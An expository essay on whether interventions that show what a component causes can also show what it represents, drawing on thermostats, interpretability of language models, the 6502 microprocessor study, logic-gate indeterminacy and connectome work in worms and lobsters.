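# From knowing what a component causes to knowing what it represents

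## What it means for a part to cause something and to represent something

In neuroscience, philosophy and artificial intelligence, a representation is a state inside a system that stands for something, usually something outside it. For example, a pattern of firing in a rat's brain may stand for the rat's place in a maze, and a pattern of numbers inside a language model may stand for the language of the text it is processing. Researchers look for such states largely by changing a part of the system and observing what happens to the rest, which helps them learn what the part causes. Philosophers of mind have long asked whether this also shows what the part represents, and the question now matters in practice to people who study the internals of artificial neural networks.

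Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, pose a thought experiment. Suppose scientists could record a brain's activity in any detail, during any task, and could also change that activity with limitless precision. According to a long line of philosophers and cognitive scientists going back to the 1970s, those scientists would still have quite a lot of work to do before they could explain thought and behaviour. Nobody has such access to a brain, but researchers do have it to artificial networks. These are programs built from many simple units, each of which computes a number (its activation) from the numbers of other units. Researchers can read and overwrite every one of those numbers, limited only by computing power.

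The thought experiment has come true for neural networks, but the explanations have not simply followed. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) had already described what is missing. Researchers have a complete low-level account of what a network's later layers do with the activations they receive, but they learn very little from it about how the network handles higher-level properties, such as whether a noun is singular.

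### Changing the parts of a thermostat

An old-fashioned thermostat is simple enough to show the problem whole. It contains a strip of two metals that bends as the room cools. Below some set temperature, say 18 degrees, the strip touches a contact, closes a circuit, and the heater comes on. Write T for the temperature of the room, S for the strip (1 if it touches the contact, 0 if not) and H for the heater (1 for on, 0 for off). Then:

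S = 1 if T < 18, and 0 otherwise

H = S

A set of variables like this, with a rule that computes each one from others, is a causal model. A component is any part that someone can single out and change. Here, it could be the strip or the contact. In an artificial network, it could be a single unit or a direction in the network's activity (a weighted combination of many units).

An intervention sets a component to a chosen value, overriding its usual rule. For example, holding the strip against the contact with a finger keeps S at 1 at any temperature, so the heater runs even in hot weather. A lesion, or ablation, removes the component or fixes it at a neutral value. If someone snaps the strip off, the heater never comes on again. An interchange intervention sets the component to a value it took on another occasion. Someone could note the strip's exact position in a room at 22 degrees, then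 hold it in that position in a room at 15. The heater would stay off in the cold room, as it would in the warm one. In a network, a researcher copies a component's activation from one input and pastes it in while the network processes another, which many researchers call activation patching. This method is attractive because the component takes on the pasted value in normal operation, whereas holding the strip with a finger or snapping it off may force it into a state it never reaches by itself.

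The interventions above firmly establish that the strip causes the heater to switch on, but they leave open whether the strip represents the room being cold.

Many parts affect whether the heater runs but have nothing to do with temperature. Removing the fuse keeps the heater off, but the fuse doesn't stand for cold, since it is in the same state in January and July. It is less clear what the thermostat's strip stands for. Its position depends on the temperature of the room, but more directly on the temperature of the strip itself. If someone lights a candle under the thermostat on a freezing night, the strip straightens and the heater goes off. The strip's position is then inaccurate if it stands for the room's temperature, but accurate if it stands for the strip's own. Intervening on the strip can't show which of these it represents, because every intervention would have the same result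 either way.

Philosophers have rival theories of what determines what a state represents. Some are based on the state's causes, others on the function that evolution, learning or design gave it. Landau and Keren (2026) point out in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that machine learning researchers mostly use the word "representation" without any such theory. This is harmless when they only want a name for an internal encoding, but it matters when they make claims about what a model represents as true of the world.

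### Vehicle, content and level of description

Philosophers distinguish a representation's vehicle from its content. The vehicle is the physical or numerical state that does the representing, such as the position of the strip in a thermostat. The content is what that state is about, such as the room being cold. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, criticize researchers who study the inner workings of networks for using the word "feature" for both. Sometimes a feature is a unit or a direction in the network's activity, and sometimes it is a property of the input, like a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. This usage obscures the difference between asking what a model represents and asking which of its states do the representing. Experiments act only on vehicles. An experimenter can bend the thermostat's strip, but needs a further argument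 to show that the strip's position represents the room being cold.

The neuroscientist David Marr held that any information-processing system can be described at three levels. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) explains these levels in the context of language models and recalls Marr's example of a cash register. The computational level describes the problem the system solves. The register's problem is addition, and the laws of arithmetic match shoppers' expectations, such as that the order of the items should make no difference to the total. The algorithmic level describes the representations and steps the system uses, such as decimal digits with carrying. The implementation level describes the wheels or transistors that perform those steps. *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* (Marr and Poggio, 1976) had earlier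 described four levels, with an additional one between algorithm and hardware, and called them "nearly independent".

Claims about representation belong to the algorithmic level, while Ku and colleagues list activation patching among the tools of the implementation level. The thermostat problem is therefore partly a problem of getting from one of Marr's levels to another. Someone who jams a wheel in a mechanical register and gets a wrong total has learned that the wheel affects the total, but not yet whether it holds the tens or the hundreds. The size of the error would be a better clue to which digit the wheel holds than the fact that an error occurred.

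### Three criteria and their tests

Harding took three criteria from the philosophy of cognitive science for when a component represents a property during a task. The component's states must carry information about the property. The system must use that information to perform the task. It must also be possible, at least in principle, for the component to misrepresent the property. Harding offers these as building blocks rather than a strict definition, and treats representation as a matter of degree.

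The usual test for information is a probe, a small model that learns to predict the property from the component's activations. Call the property Z and the activations h. The information that h carries about Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property before anyone looks at the activations and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's expected error, if one measures it as cross-entropy (a standard penalty for giving low probability to the right answer), can never fall below H(Z | h). So a probe with a low error proves that the information is there. A probe that fails proves much less, because a better one might succeed. And success can come too easily: activations preserve most of what was in the input, so a powerful probe may work the property out for itself. In any case information is cheap. The strip carries information about the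 cold, and so does frost on the window.

The standard test for use is ablation, in which researchers remove the information and see whether the system does worse. Harding's version is stricter than a plain lesion. The intervention must make every plausible probe for the property less certain while leaving probes for other properties roughly unchanged, because one component can represent several properties. For example, BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, rightly completes "The man with the children … at us" with "waves" and not "wave". If a researcher wiped out the information about which nouns are singular and BERT began to waver between the two verbs, that wouldn't prove that BERT had been using this information. The same activations may also carry the sentence's grammatical structure, and if the edit scrambled that too, the scrambling could have caused the wavering. Harding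 accepts that no experimenter can check every other property, and that when two properties go together too closely to separate, there may be no fact about which of them the component represents.

The possibility of error is the least familiar of the three, and one way to test it is to induce a mistake. Geiger and colleagues imagine a system with a variable that records whether two faces wear the same expression. When both faces smile but the experimenter sets the variable to "different", the system's final answer is wrong in the way one would predict. Harding's own test repairs a mistake instead. Suppose BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and the researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher edits the activations until the probes classify the word as a noun, changing as little else as possible, and checks whether BERT now rates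 the sentence as more acceptable. An interchange intervention is not quite a substitute for this test, because it puts the component into the state it has on some other input, and the experimenter has to assume that the component represented that input correctly.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the third criterion, the possibility of error, on the ground that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. It also objects to tying representation to a task, because a claim that holds only for one task explains less than a general one. The second objection has some force, since most people who ask whether a model represents truth, for example, are not asking about a single task. The first seems weaker, because without the possibility of error it is hard to say what distinguishes the strip from the frost.

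Geiger and colleagues themselves raise a deeper difficulty about error. A network might follow a simple procedure for telling same from different, except that it treats one pair of different things as the same. It can be described as following the simple procedure and making a mistake, or as following a slightly more complicated procedure without any mistake, and the second description fits the causal facts better. The thermostat has the same problem, because its strip was never wrong if what it represents is "the room is cold and there is no candle under the thermostat." To call anything a misrepresentation, then, a researcher has to prefer a simpler, slightly less accurate description. That preference may be justified because the simpler description predicts new cases better, or because the larger system treats the odd output as an error and corrects it. But the match between description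 and system is not enough to justify it, even where the match amounts to causal abstraction, meaning that interventions on the description and on the system have matching effects.

### Information, usability and use

People who disagree about whether a state is a representation are often applying different criteria. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) addresses this without choosing a single definition. It distinguishes four aspects: a state may carry information, the information may be useful for the system's goals, it may be in a usable format, and the system may actually use it. The paper builds three levels of thinking about representation from these aspects and doesn't rank any level above the others.

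| Level | What counts as a representation | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Information | Any state that depends statistically on something in the world | Error, and any single content |
| 2. Usable | A state with goal-relevant information, in a format that later parts could read, or both | Whether the system makes any use of it |
| 3. Used | A state that makes a difference to later processing or behaviour | States that matter only for later learning; often the exact content |

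At the first level, where representing something only means carrying information about it, a person's heart rate represents their excitement. A cell in the visual cortex that responds to edges represents an edge in the image, a boundary between objects and a patch of texture, all at the same time. Representations at this level also can't be mistaken. Someone who puts on prism glasses that flip the view will reach to the wrong side of a cup, even though their brain states carry as much information about the cup as before.

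The second level concerns what the system could do with the information. The retina's output contains the identity of the object in view, but a simple decoder could read it only after several more stages of processing. Information can also be readable but useless for the system's current goal. The texture of a maze's walls doesn't help a rat find its way through, though it could help if the rat tried to climb out. Most probing experiments are at this level, and their weakness is that a perfectly readable state may have no effect on anything else in the system.

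The third level requires causal evidence, which ablation and patching can provide. Baker and colleagues warn that a causal effect on behaviour is not enough to determine content. Their example is an animal that catches worms. A stroke or random noise in its neurons might change how it responds to prey, but not by way of any content. If an experimenter stimulated just the right neurons, however, the animal might hallucinate a worm, and the content of that state would drive its response. Behaviour changes in all three cases, so something more than the causal effect must distinguish the last from the other two.

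According to the paper, a state that represents something must have the particular causal profile that goes with the proposed content, not just some effect. Hitting a thermostat with a hammer affects the heater, and so does bending the strip by exactly the amount that a temperature of 15 degrees would bend it. Only bending the strip this way produces what would have been the right response to a cold room. Precise interventions are therefore much more informative than crude ones, but they don't settle what the state represents. A hallucinated worm and a hallucinated small moving object could produce the same snap of the jaws. To choose between these two contents, Baker and colleagues say, researchers must rely on hypotheses about the animal's goals and about what each part contributes to them.

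### What researchers understand by the word

In *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, Favela and Machery (2023) tested how researchers use the word "represent". Of the 736 people who completed the survey, the analysis covered 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers. Participants read short accounts of experiments in which part of a brain reacted to pictures, such as faces, and rated six descriptions of the reaction on a seven-point scale. The scientists were comfortable with causal wording such as "responding to" and "processing". Their average answer for "representing" was "neither agree nor disagree", and most answers fell near that midpoint rather than splitting into two camps. Yet a very large majority in every discipline said that cognition involves representations.

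Two of the results are relevant to Harding's criteria. Some participants learned that a wider network used the brain area's response, but this had no detectable effect on their willingness to say "representing". When an area that normally responds to faces responded once to a house, neuroscientists and psychologists were on average unwilling to call it a misrepresentation. Favela and Machery take such answers as signs that the concept of representation is imprecise, and that the sciences might have to reform it or give it up.

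In a commentary on the survey, Richmond (2023) finds the experiments revealing but argues that their design does not suit that goal, and that the conclusion rests on an implausible assumption about how scientific concepts work. The midpoint answers can be read in more than one way. A neuroscientist who reads a few lines about a face area and ticks the middle box may be unsure what a representation is, or may just want to know more about the face area.

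## The 6502 microprocessor: every transistor known, the computation not found

The MOS 6502 is a simple processor from 1975 that powered early home computers such as the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Engineers understand how it works because a small team of them designed it, which made it useful for testing the methods of neuroscience. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017), two neuroscientists who had come to doubt those methods, applied them to the chip as if it were a brain and compared the results with what engineers already knew.

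Jonas and Kording had far better access to the chip than anyone has to a brain. Another team had dissolved its casing with acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and traced the wiring of all 3,510 transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip. The resulting map is the chip's version of a connectome, the complete wiring map that biologists now have for a few small animals. With it, Jonas and Kording could simulate the chip, record every transistor at every moment and change any of them.

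They also knew what a good answer would look like. A processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts that carry it out. If the instruction is to add, the arithmetic unit adds two numbers and puts the result in a register, a small store that holds one number. The arithmetic unit contains an eight-bit adder made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, each built from a few transistors. The test was whether the methods of neuroscience would lead to anything like this description.

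### Breaking one transistor at a time

The "behaviours" in the study were three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play them, so a game counted as working if it started up and showed its first frame. Jonas and Kording lesioned every transistor on the chip, one at a time, by forcing its input high, which held it permanently on. After each lesion, they tried all three games again.

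Lesions of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and lesions of 1,560 stopped all three games. Lesions of another 200 stopped two games, and lesions of 186 stopped only one. (The published counts add up to 3,511, one too many.) A neuroscientist who found 186 neurons like these last transistors might well conclude that some of them were dedicated to Donkey Kong.

Jonas and Kording call that finding "grossly misleading". A transistor does something simple, such as helping to add two bits, and it does the same thing in every game. Losing it stops a game only if the game needs that operation before the first frame. Suppose Donkey Kong were the only one of the three games to do decimal arithmetic while starting up. Breaking a transistor in the decimal circuitry would then stop Donkey Kong alone, and the transistor would look like a Donkey Kong transistor until someone tried a fourth game that also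 used decimals while starting up. The transistor is necessary for Donkey Kong to start, but it is a mistake to name its function after the game that failed.

The other results are easy to misread too. A transistor whose lesion did nothing may still matter, because it may already have been on whenever the chip needed it during start-up. The 1,560 transistors whose lesions stopped everything presumably include parts of the clock, the instruction decoder and the adder, which do different jobs but look the same in this test.

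Bigger lesions may give more sensible results. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) imagines a neuropsychologist who collects a hundred computers with hammer damage, picks out those with faulty video, and finds that their damage overlaps at the video card. This correctly links the card to video, because the lesion roughly matches a real unit of the machine. Jonas and Kording accept that destroying the whole graphics chip might give a similarly sensible result, but they object to calling it understanding, because it shows where the picture comes from but not how the machine produces it.

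### What the other analyses got right and wrong

Neuroscientists often sort neurons into types by their connections. Jonas and Kording did a similar analysis of the part of the chip that contains three of its registers. One resulting group consisted of transistors that store a bit from one clock tick to the next. Two groups were mostly inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1, and another controlled when the registers exchange data with a shared set of wires. These differences are real, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor, so the "types" reflect positions in a circuit, and a list of them falls far short of explaining how the processor works.

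The results on tuning were worse. A tuning curve shows how a neuron's firing rate varies with some property of the stimulus, such as brightness. Jonas and Kording counted each time a transistor switched on as a spike and plotted the rate against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors had curves as neat as those of cells in the visual cortex. Jonas and Kording show five of them, and knew from the chip's design that none was directly involved in setting the pixel's brightness. The curves probably arose because both brightness and the chip's activity vary between stages of a game. In Harding's terms, the transistors carried information about brightness that the chip didn't use to set brightness.

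Activity can also mislead by making an important component look unimportant. In *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024) trained a small artificial network to continue a chaotic signal. One of its units barely fluctuated, yet it contributed a great deal to the output because of how later stages transformed its activity.

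Granger causality, despite its name, is a test of prediction. X "Granger-causes" Y if adding the past of X improves a prediction of Y made from Y's own past. Jonas and Kording applied this test to the average activity of five regions of the chip. It correctly indicated that the registers influence the accumulator (the register where the results of arithmetic collect) and that the decoder influences the status bits. But for Donkey Kong it also indicated communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and for Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Only someone who already knew the chip's design could have told which results were correct.

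Jonas and Kording got their best result by compressing the activity of the whole chip during Space Invaders into six components, each a pattern of transistors whose activity rises and falls together. They compared these components with 25 signals inside the chip whose purpose they knew. Two components matched the two phases of the clock, and a third matched the signal that switches the chip between reading and writing memory, so the method recovered some of the chip's real variables. But they could label the components only because they already knew what the 25 signals did. They also chose six components because that number gave the most interpretable results. And finding the clock explains very little about the computation, because the clock runs the same way whatever the processor is computing.

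### One gate, two functions

Some questions about a part stay open even for someone who knows everything it does, whether or not weak methods explain these failures. *The indeterminacy of computation* (Fresco, Copeland and Wolf, 2021) describes a gate that works with two voltage ranges, low (0.2 to 0.7 volts) and high (1.0 to 1.5 volts). Its output is high only when both inputs are high.

| Input A | Input B | Output | If high means 1 | If low means 1 |
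|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low | high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high | low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high | high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

If high means 1, the gate computes AND, because the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. If low means 1, it computes OR, because the output is 1 when at least one input is 1. No experiment on the gate can show whether it computes AND or OR, because the last two columns only relabel the voltages in the first three. The engineer Ralph Slutz had essentially this example in about 1950, and philosophers including Ned Block, Mark Sprevak and Oron Shagrir have argued about it since.

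Some circuits escape the problem. An inverter computes NOT under either labelling, and a one-bit adder is still a one-bit adder after the labels change places. This means that the 6502's eight-bit adder adds under both labellings, but it adds different numbers. The chip's makers give an example in their *MCS6500 Microcomputer Family Programming Manual*: 13 plus 211 plus a carry of 1 makes 225. If low means 1 instead, every byte *x* becomes 255 − *x* and every carry flips. The same voltages now stand for 242 plus 44 plus a carry of 0, which makes 286, and the circuit duly outputs 30 with a carry of 1 (worth 256). Both sums are correct. In general, if the inputs are A, B and carry C, then

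(255 − A) + (255 − B) + (1 − C) = 511 − (A + B + C)

and the right-hand side is just the old nine-bit result with all its bits flipped. A researcher could therefore prove that the circuit adds and still not know which numbers it is adding.

To find out, the researcher has to look beyond the adder. Suppose a game draws three spare ships when a certain byte has high voltage on its last two wires and low voltage on the other six. Under the usual labelling this byte is 3, and under the other it is 252. The usual labelling clearly describes what the game is doing better. Fresco and colleagues recommend a similar step in neuroscience. After showing that a group of neurons computes some function, a researcher should check the neighbouring structures before concluding that this function, rather than another that fits equally well, explains the animal's behaviour.

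The ambiguity can also come from the choice of which voltages count as 0 and which as 1. Shagrir, in *Content, Computation and Externalism*, describes a pair of gates with three voltage ranges. If only voltages above 5 count as 1, one gate computes AND, the other computes XOR (exactly one input is 1), and together they add two bits. If everything above 2.5 volts counts as 1, both gates compute OR. The device has both structures at once, and Shagrir argues that its task, and therefore what its states represent, determines which one is its computation.

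Frances Egan disagrees. In her *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, she accepts that facts outside the device matter, but says these are ordinary causal facts about how voltages affect behaviour, and that content is only a "gloss" on them. In *In defense of the semantic view of computation*, Shagrir (2018) replies to critics of this sort that his view accounts for the outside facts better than their alternatives do. One can also avoid the choice by saying that the gate computes nothing more than its pattern of voltages, but Fresco and colleagues point out that an electrical AND gate and one that runs on water pressure would then no longer compute the same function. The dispute between Shagrir and Egan makes less difference than it seems to for someone studying an unknown chip, because both would send them to look outside the gate. They disagree about whether a complete causal account of the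 surroundings would leave anything out.

### One byte, four readings

A byte is still ambiguous even after everyone agrees that a high voltage means 1. Here are four readings of 10010101 on the 6502, each with the part of the surrounding program that would confirm it.

| Reading | Value | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Unsigned number | 149 | The program checks the carry flag, which marks sums above 255 |
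| Signed number | −107 | The program checks the overflow flag, which marks results outside −128 to +127 |
| Decimal digits | 95 | The program has switched on decimal mode |
| Instruction | "Store the accumulator in memory" | The processor reaches the byte when it is due to fetch an instruction |

As an unsigned number, the byte 10010101 is 128 + 16 + 4 + 1 = 149. As a signed number, it is −107, because the leftmost bit counts as −128 instead of 128. In decimal mode, each half of the byte holds one digit, so 1001 and 0101 are 9 and 5. The byte is also the code for one form of the instruction STA, which copies the accumulator into memory at an address that depends on another register.

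The signed and unsigned readings are the hardest to separate because the chip uses the same adder for both. According to the manual, a programmer can do signed arithmetic "by merely changing the way the results are interpreted". Suppose a program adds 01101011, which is 107 in either reading, to 10010101, which is 149 unsigned and −107 signed. The result is 00000000 with the carry flag on and the overflow flag off. If the bytes are unsigned, the true sum is 256, which is too big for one byte, so the program has to pass the carry on to the next byte. If they are signed, the result of 0 is already correct, and the program should ignore the carry. Every transistor in the adder behaves identically in both cases, and the difference lies in what the program does afterwards.

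Decimal mode is different because it changes what the chip does. If a program adds 5 to 10010101 in the ordinary mode, the result is 10011010, which can be read as 154 or −102. In decimal mode, 10010101 stands for 95, so the result is 00000000 with a carry, which represents 100. Someone who tested the adder without noticing the decimal flag would sometimes get seemingly wrong answers and not know why.

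Well-chosen interventions can settle how to interpret a byte. Suppose a game uses a byte to set how far a character moves, and an experimenter overwrites it with different values. Values from 1 to 127 move the character right. Values from 128 to 255 move it left, and of these, 255 moves it the shortest distance. The pattern looks strange until the byte is read as a signed number, with 255 meaning −1. A lesion that stopped the game would not have revealed this pattern. But to explain it, the experimenter must already know about signed numbers or invent them.

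### Better lesions and finer measurements

Jonas and Kording grant that their lesion experiment was crude. They write that lesions could have been more informative if the processor had been performing the same arithmetic operation at every step, and that controlling exactly which code was running would also have helped. On a chip that did nothing but add, the size of the errors would be a clue, as with the jammed wheel in the cash register. Sums wrong by exactly 8 would suggest a fault in the fourth bit of the adder. Whether a game starts is a yes-or-no result, which gives no such clue. Jonas and Kording add that neuroscientists have the same trouble, because it is extremely hard to find a behaviour that needs only one operation of the brain.

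Other neuroscientists were divided. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* (2016), Terrence Sejnowski calls the comparison "provocative, but misleading", partly because a chip's software is separate from its hardware, while in a brain "the software is the hardware". This is a good objection to the Donkey Kong transistor example. The games exist only in the software, so nobody should have expected a transistor to be specific to one of them, but a brain might contain parts that are specific to one behaviour. Still, a researcher could not have worked out from the lesion results alone which kind of system it was. Anthony Zador, who was more sympathetic, said that neuroscientists can attribute functions to brain areas without understanding how the brain computes.

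Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, examined a different weakness, the practice of breaking one part at a time. They evolved a network of only 19 neurons to play Space Invaders. It averaged 337 points, well above the 148 for random play but far below the roughly 1,650 for a human. They then removed each neuron and cut each connection separately, and the results seemed to contradict each other. Removing neuron 0 made almost no difference, but cutting neuron 0's connection to itself did more damage than any other cut, even though removing the neuron also removes that connection.

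So they also lesioned parts in combination. They gave each part a Shapley value, a measure from game theory for dividing a joint result fairly among the contributors:

φ(i) = average over all orderings of [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here S is the set of parts that come before part *i* in a given ordering, and v is the network's score when only the listed parts are intact. A part that helps in most combinations gets a high value, and one that does harm on average gets a negative value. Nineteen neurons allow more than half a million combinations, so Fakhar and Hilgetag sampled 1,000 orderings instead of testing every combination. Neuron 0 now ranked as the most important neuron and its loop as the most important connection. A connection from one of the inputs to neuron 0 had a clearly negative value.

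Neuron 0 is the output for "no action". The input excites it and the loop inhibits it. Without the loop, neuron 0 wins too often and the player freezes. Cutting the excitatory connection as well lets the player recover, and removing the whole neuron was harmless for the same reason. Single lesions had therefore given a false picture of what each part contributes, which combined lesions corrected. Fakhar and Hilgetag state that Shapley values don't reveal what a part computes. They could interpret neuron 0 because they knew which output produced which move in the game. Otherwise, they would have known that the network performs better when neuron 0 is suppressed, but not that the neuron represents "no action".

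Combined lesions would be much harder to carry out on the 6502, which has more than six million pairs of transistors. Wang and Kording (2022), in *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, instead measured the direct effects of one transistor on another. They disturbed each transistor at a chosen moment and recorded which others changed within half a clock tick. They treated transistors that behaved identically as one. In the first stretch of Donkey Kong, only about 300 of some 36,000 pairs showed an effect.

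These effects also varied with time. Transistor 452, which is close to the clock wiring, affected a large part of the chip at one moment, a few transistors at an earlier one, and hardly any before that. Transistor 134 affected nothing at the moment of the test, although its wires lead to other transistors. But when Wang and Kording examined transistors at the same moment in different games, they found broadly similar effects in each game. This is what we would expect if the transistors do the same job in every game, and it is further evidence against the idea of a Donkey Kong transistor.

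Wang and Kording then trained a neural network on known cause-effect pairs from half of the chip and had it find such pairs in the other half from recordings alone. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.48 on average for Donkey Kong, against 0.13 for Granger causality. It did about as well on the two games it hadn't trained on. So the arrows Jonas and Kording drew between regions can be improved. But even a perfect set of arrows between transistors would not have labels such as "adder" or "register", let alone "number of ships".

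### How engineers recover a circuit's functions

*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) attributes the failure on the 6502 to the lack of a prior theory of which structures play which roles, not a lack of data. Jonas and Kording had such a theory but kept it out of their analyses. They say that if they had known the chip contained adders, they could have searched for them. Professional reverse engineers do search for known components such as adders when they check unknown chips for hidden backdoors, stolen designs and security flaws. They usually start from a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them.

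Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 187 papers from this field. They describe a process that begins by dividing the "sea of gates" into groups. Gates in the same module tend to have more connections to each other than to the rest of the chip, and they often sit close together. The bits of one number usually go through the same operations, so the circuits around them look alike, and they tend to share control signals. Some of this resembles the clustering of the 6502's transistors, but the engineers already know that chips contain registers and multi-bit numbers. When they find eight similar storage cells under one control signal, they have a good idea of what the cells are.

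Next they try to identify each group. Many methods compare its structure or behaviour with a library of known modules. A chain of carries suggests arithmetic, and feedback loops suggest a circuit that tracks which step the chip has reached. The engineers must also work out which wire carries which bit. In arithmetic circuits, the lowest input bits usually affect many output bits because carries travel upwards, while the highest affect only a few. These are purely causal facts, of the kind that Wang and Kording measured between transistors, and engineers can use them to order the bits only if they already suspect that the circuit does arithmetic.

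An engineer who suspects that a circuit is an adder can try to prove it. A computer program compares the circuit with a textbook adder, searching for any input on which their outputs differ. If it can show that there is none, the two are equivalent. For an eight-bit adder with a carry, this covers 131,072 possible inputs. The proof is a much stronger result than anything in the neuroscience analyses of the 6502, but it depends on the engineer having guessed "adder" and matched the wires correctly. It also doesn't remove the ambiguity about voltages, because an adder would pass the test under either labelling.

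The later steps are less developed. To recover an algorithm, engineers have to combine the modules that process data with the circuitry that controls them, and few papers attempt this. One team traced a circuit's behaviour on real inputs, then used a partly automatic simulation to produce a Python program that behaves the same way. The next step, which Karadağ and colleagues call sensemaking, is to work out what the recovered algorithm is for in the setting where the chip operates. They describe this step as largely unexplored, and the only method in the literature is for experts to do it by hand.

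Nearly all the methods for the earlier steps assume a netlist without errors, although netlists from real chips contain them. Some assume that someone has already divided the circuit correctly, or that the matching of wires to inputs and outputs is known. Real designs often break such assumptions, for example when optimization software merges logic across module boundaries. Nobody has automated the whole process. Karadağ and colleagues could reproduce the key results of only seven of the 187 papers, mostly because the necessary code or data for the others had not been published.

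All this applies to machines that other engineers built from textbook parts. Neuroscientists have no comparable library of modules for the brain, nor a list of 25 known signals. Jonas and Kording think the right hypothesis about the brain would be reasonably easy to test. But the number of possible models is enormous, and they warn that if the brain is not simple, guessing and testing may never find the right one.

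## Worm and fly: complete wiring and activity maps

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long, and its usual form, the hermaphrodite, has 302 neurons. In 1986, biologists published a map of the connections between all of them, the first connectome of a whole animal. According to Kyllmann and Keesey's *Connectomes* (2026), this took about a decade, with skilled tracers following each neuron through printed microscope images in felt-tip pen. The map made the worm a good test of how much a wiring diagram explains, though unlike the 6502 chip, the worm has no designers who could say how it works.

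The map soon helped explain how worms escape from a touch. *Novel Technological Advances in Functional Connectomics in C. elegans* (DiLoreto, Chute and colleagues, 2019) describes experiments in which biologists killed neurons in the touch circuit with a laser and observed how the worms moved afterwards. The biologists found six neurons that promote forward movement and four that promote backward movement. But DiLoreto and colleagues conclude that the wiring can't predict how the nervous system as a whole produces behaviour.

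The neuroscientist Alex Gomez-Marin is harsher, writing in *Promisomics and the Short-Circuiting of Mind* (2021) that the connectome taught us "virtually nothing" about the worm's behaviour. He objects that people draw "vertical" conclusions about behaviour or thought from a connectome, which is a "horizontal" result that relates neurons to other neurons. "Virtually nothing" seems too strong, given the work on touch. But that work does support his distinction, because biologists learned which neurons to call "forward" and "backward" by watching worms crawl.

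### Why the wiring leaves so much open

Electron microscope images show where one neuron can signal to another, but they don't directly show whether the first neuron excites or inhibits the second, or how strongly. Even knowing which chemicals a neuron makes may not be enough to tell. The worm's neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit its partner AIY with glutamate, but it excites AIY by releasing a peptide, as Randi, Sharma and colleagues point out in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023).

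Neurons also signal without synapses, by releasing peptides and other chemicals that drift through the surrounding fluid and act on any cell with the right receptor. The connectome doesn't show this route because it involves no physical connection between the cells.

The same wires can also serve several functions, so the wiring diagram alone does not show which response to expect. The sensory neuron ASH responds to a touch on the nose, to concentrated solutions such as very salty ones, and to various repellent chemicals. All of them make the worm back away, but DiLoreto and colleagues describe different molecular routes within the same connections. A touch activates ASH weakly, and the neurons that receive its signal respond through one type of glutamate receptor. A concentrated solution activates ASH more strongly and brings in a second type. In another circuit, a pheromone repels hermaphrodites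 through the neuron ADL, but a neighbouring neuron can suppress this response, depending on how active one of its receptors is.

### Nine circuits for one set of recordings

Recording the neurons' activity doesn't necessarily reveal how a circuit works either. In the early 1980s, Eve Marder and Judith Eisen were studying a small group of lobster neurons that drive rhythmic stomach movements. In *Understanding Brains*, Marder (2015) recalls their "horror" on realizing that nine different circuits connecting three types of neuron (AB, PD and LP) could fit all their recordings.

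One puzzle was that AB showed signs of inhibition whenever LP fired, as if LP had a synapse onto AB. Marder and Eisen used light to inactivate single neurons or pairs of them, and found that LP's inhibition reached AB indirectly, through AB's electrical connection with PD. Lesions worked much better here than on the 6502 because the researchers had a short list of candidate circuits and could choose lesions that would distinguish between those circuits.

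Marder warns that the true circuit diagram would not have ended their difficulties. She and her colleagues later built a computer model of only five neurons, based loosely on a similar circuit in crabs. They found three entirely different mechanisms that could change the circuit's rhythm in almost the same way. An experimenter who saw only that change could not have told which mechanism caused it. Marder sees a connectome as a starting point for understanding a circuit. She expects the many parallel routes in large brains to make the effects of any intervention harder to interpret.

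### Stimulating the worm's neurons one at a time

Randi and colleagues have probably come closest to an interventional map of an animal's nervous system. They engineered worms whose neurons respond to a pulse of light and contain a protein that glows more brightly when the neuron is active. They held each worm still under a microscope, activated one neuron every 30 seconds and recorded how the others in the head responded. Across 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head.

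By a strict statistical test, 1,310 of these pairs were "functionally connected", meaning that activating the first neuron reliably changed the activity of the second. The signal may have passed through other neurons on the way, so functionally connected pairs don't necessarily share a synapse. The shortest wiring path between them averaged 2.1 steps. In many pairs that do share a synapse, the second neuron reliably failed to respond.

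Randi and colleagues simulated the worm's network to see what responses its wiring predicts. They took the strength of each connection from the connectome and estimated its sign from gene activity. Pairs of neurons with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones. Across all pairs, however, R² was below zero (1 would be perfect agreement), so guessing the average measured response for every pair would have been more accurate. Agreement remained poor even when they adjusted the strengths and signs to fit the measurements, without adding new connections.

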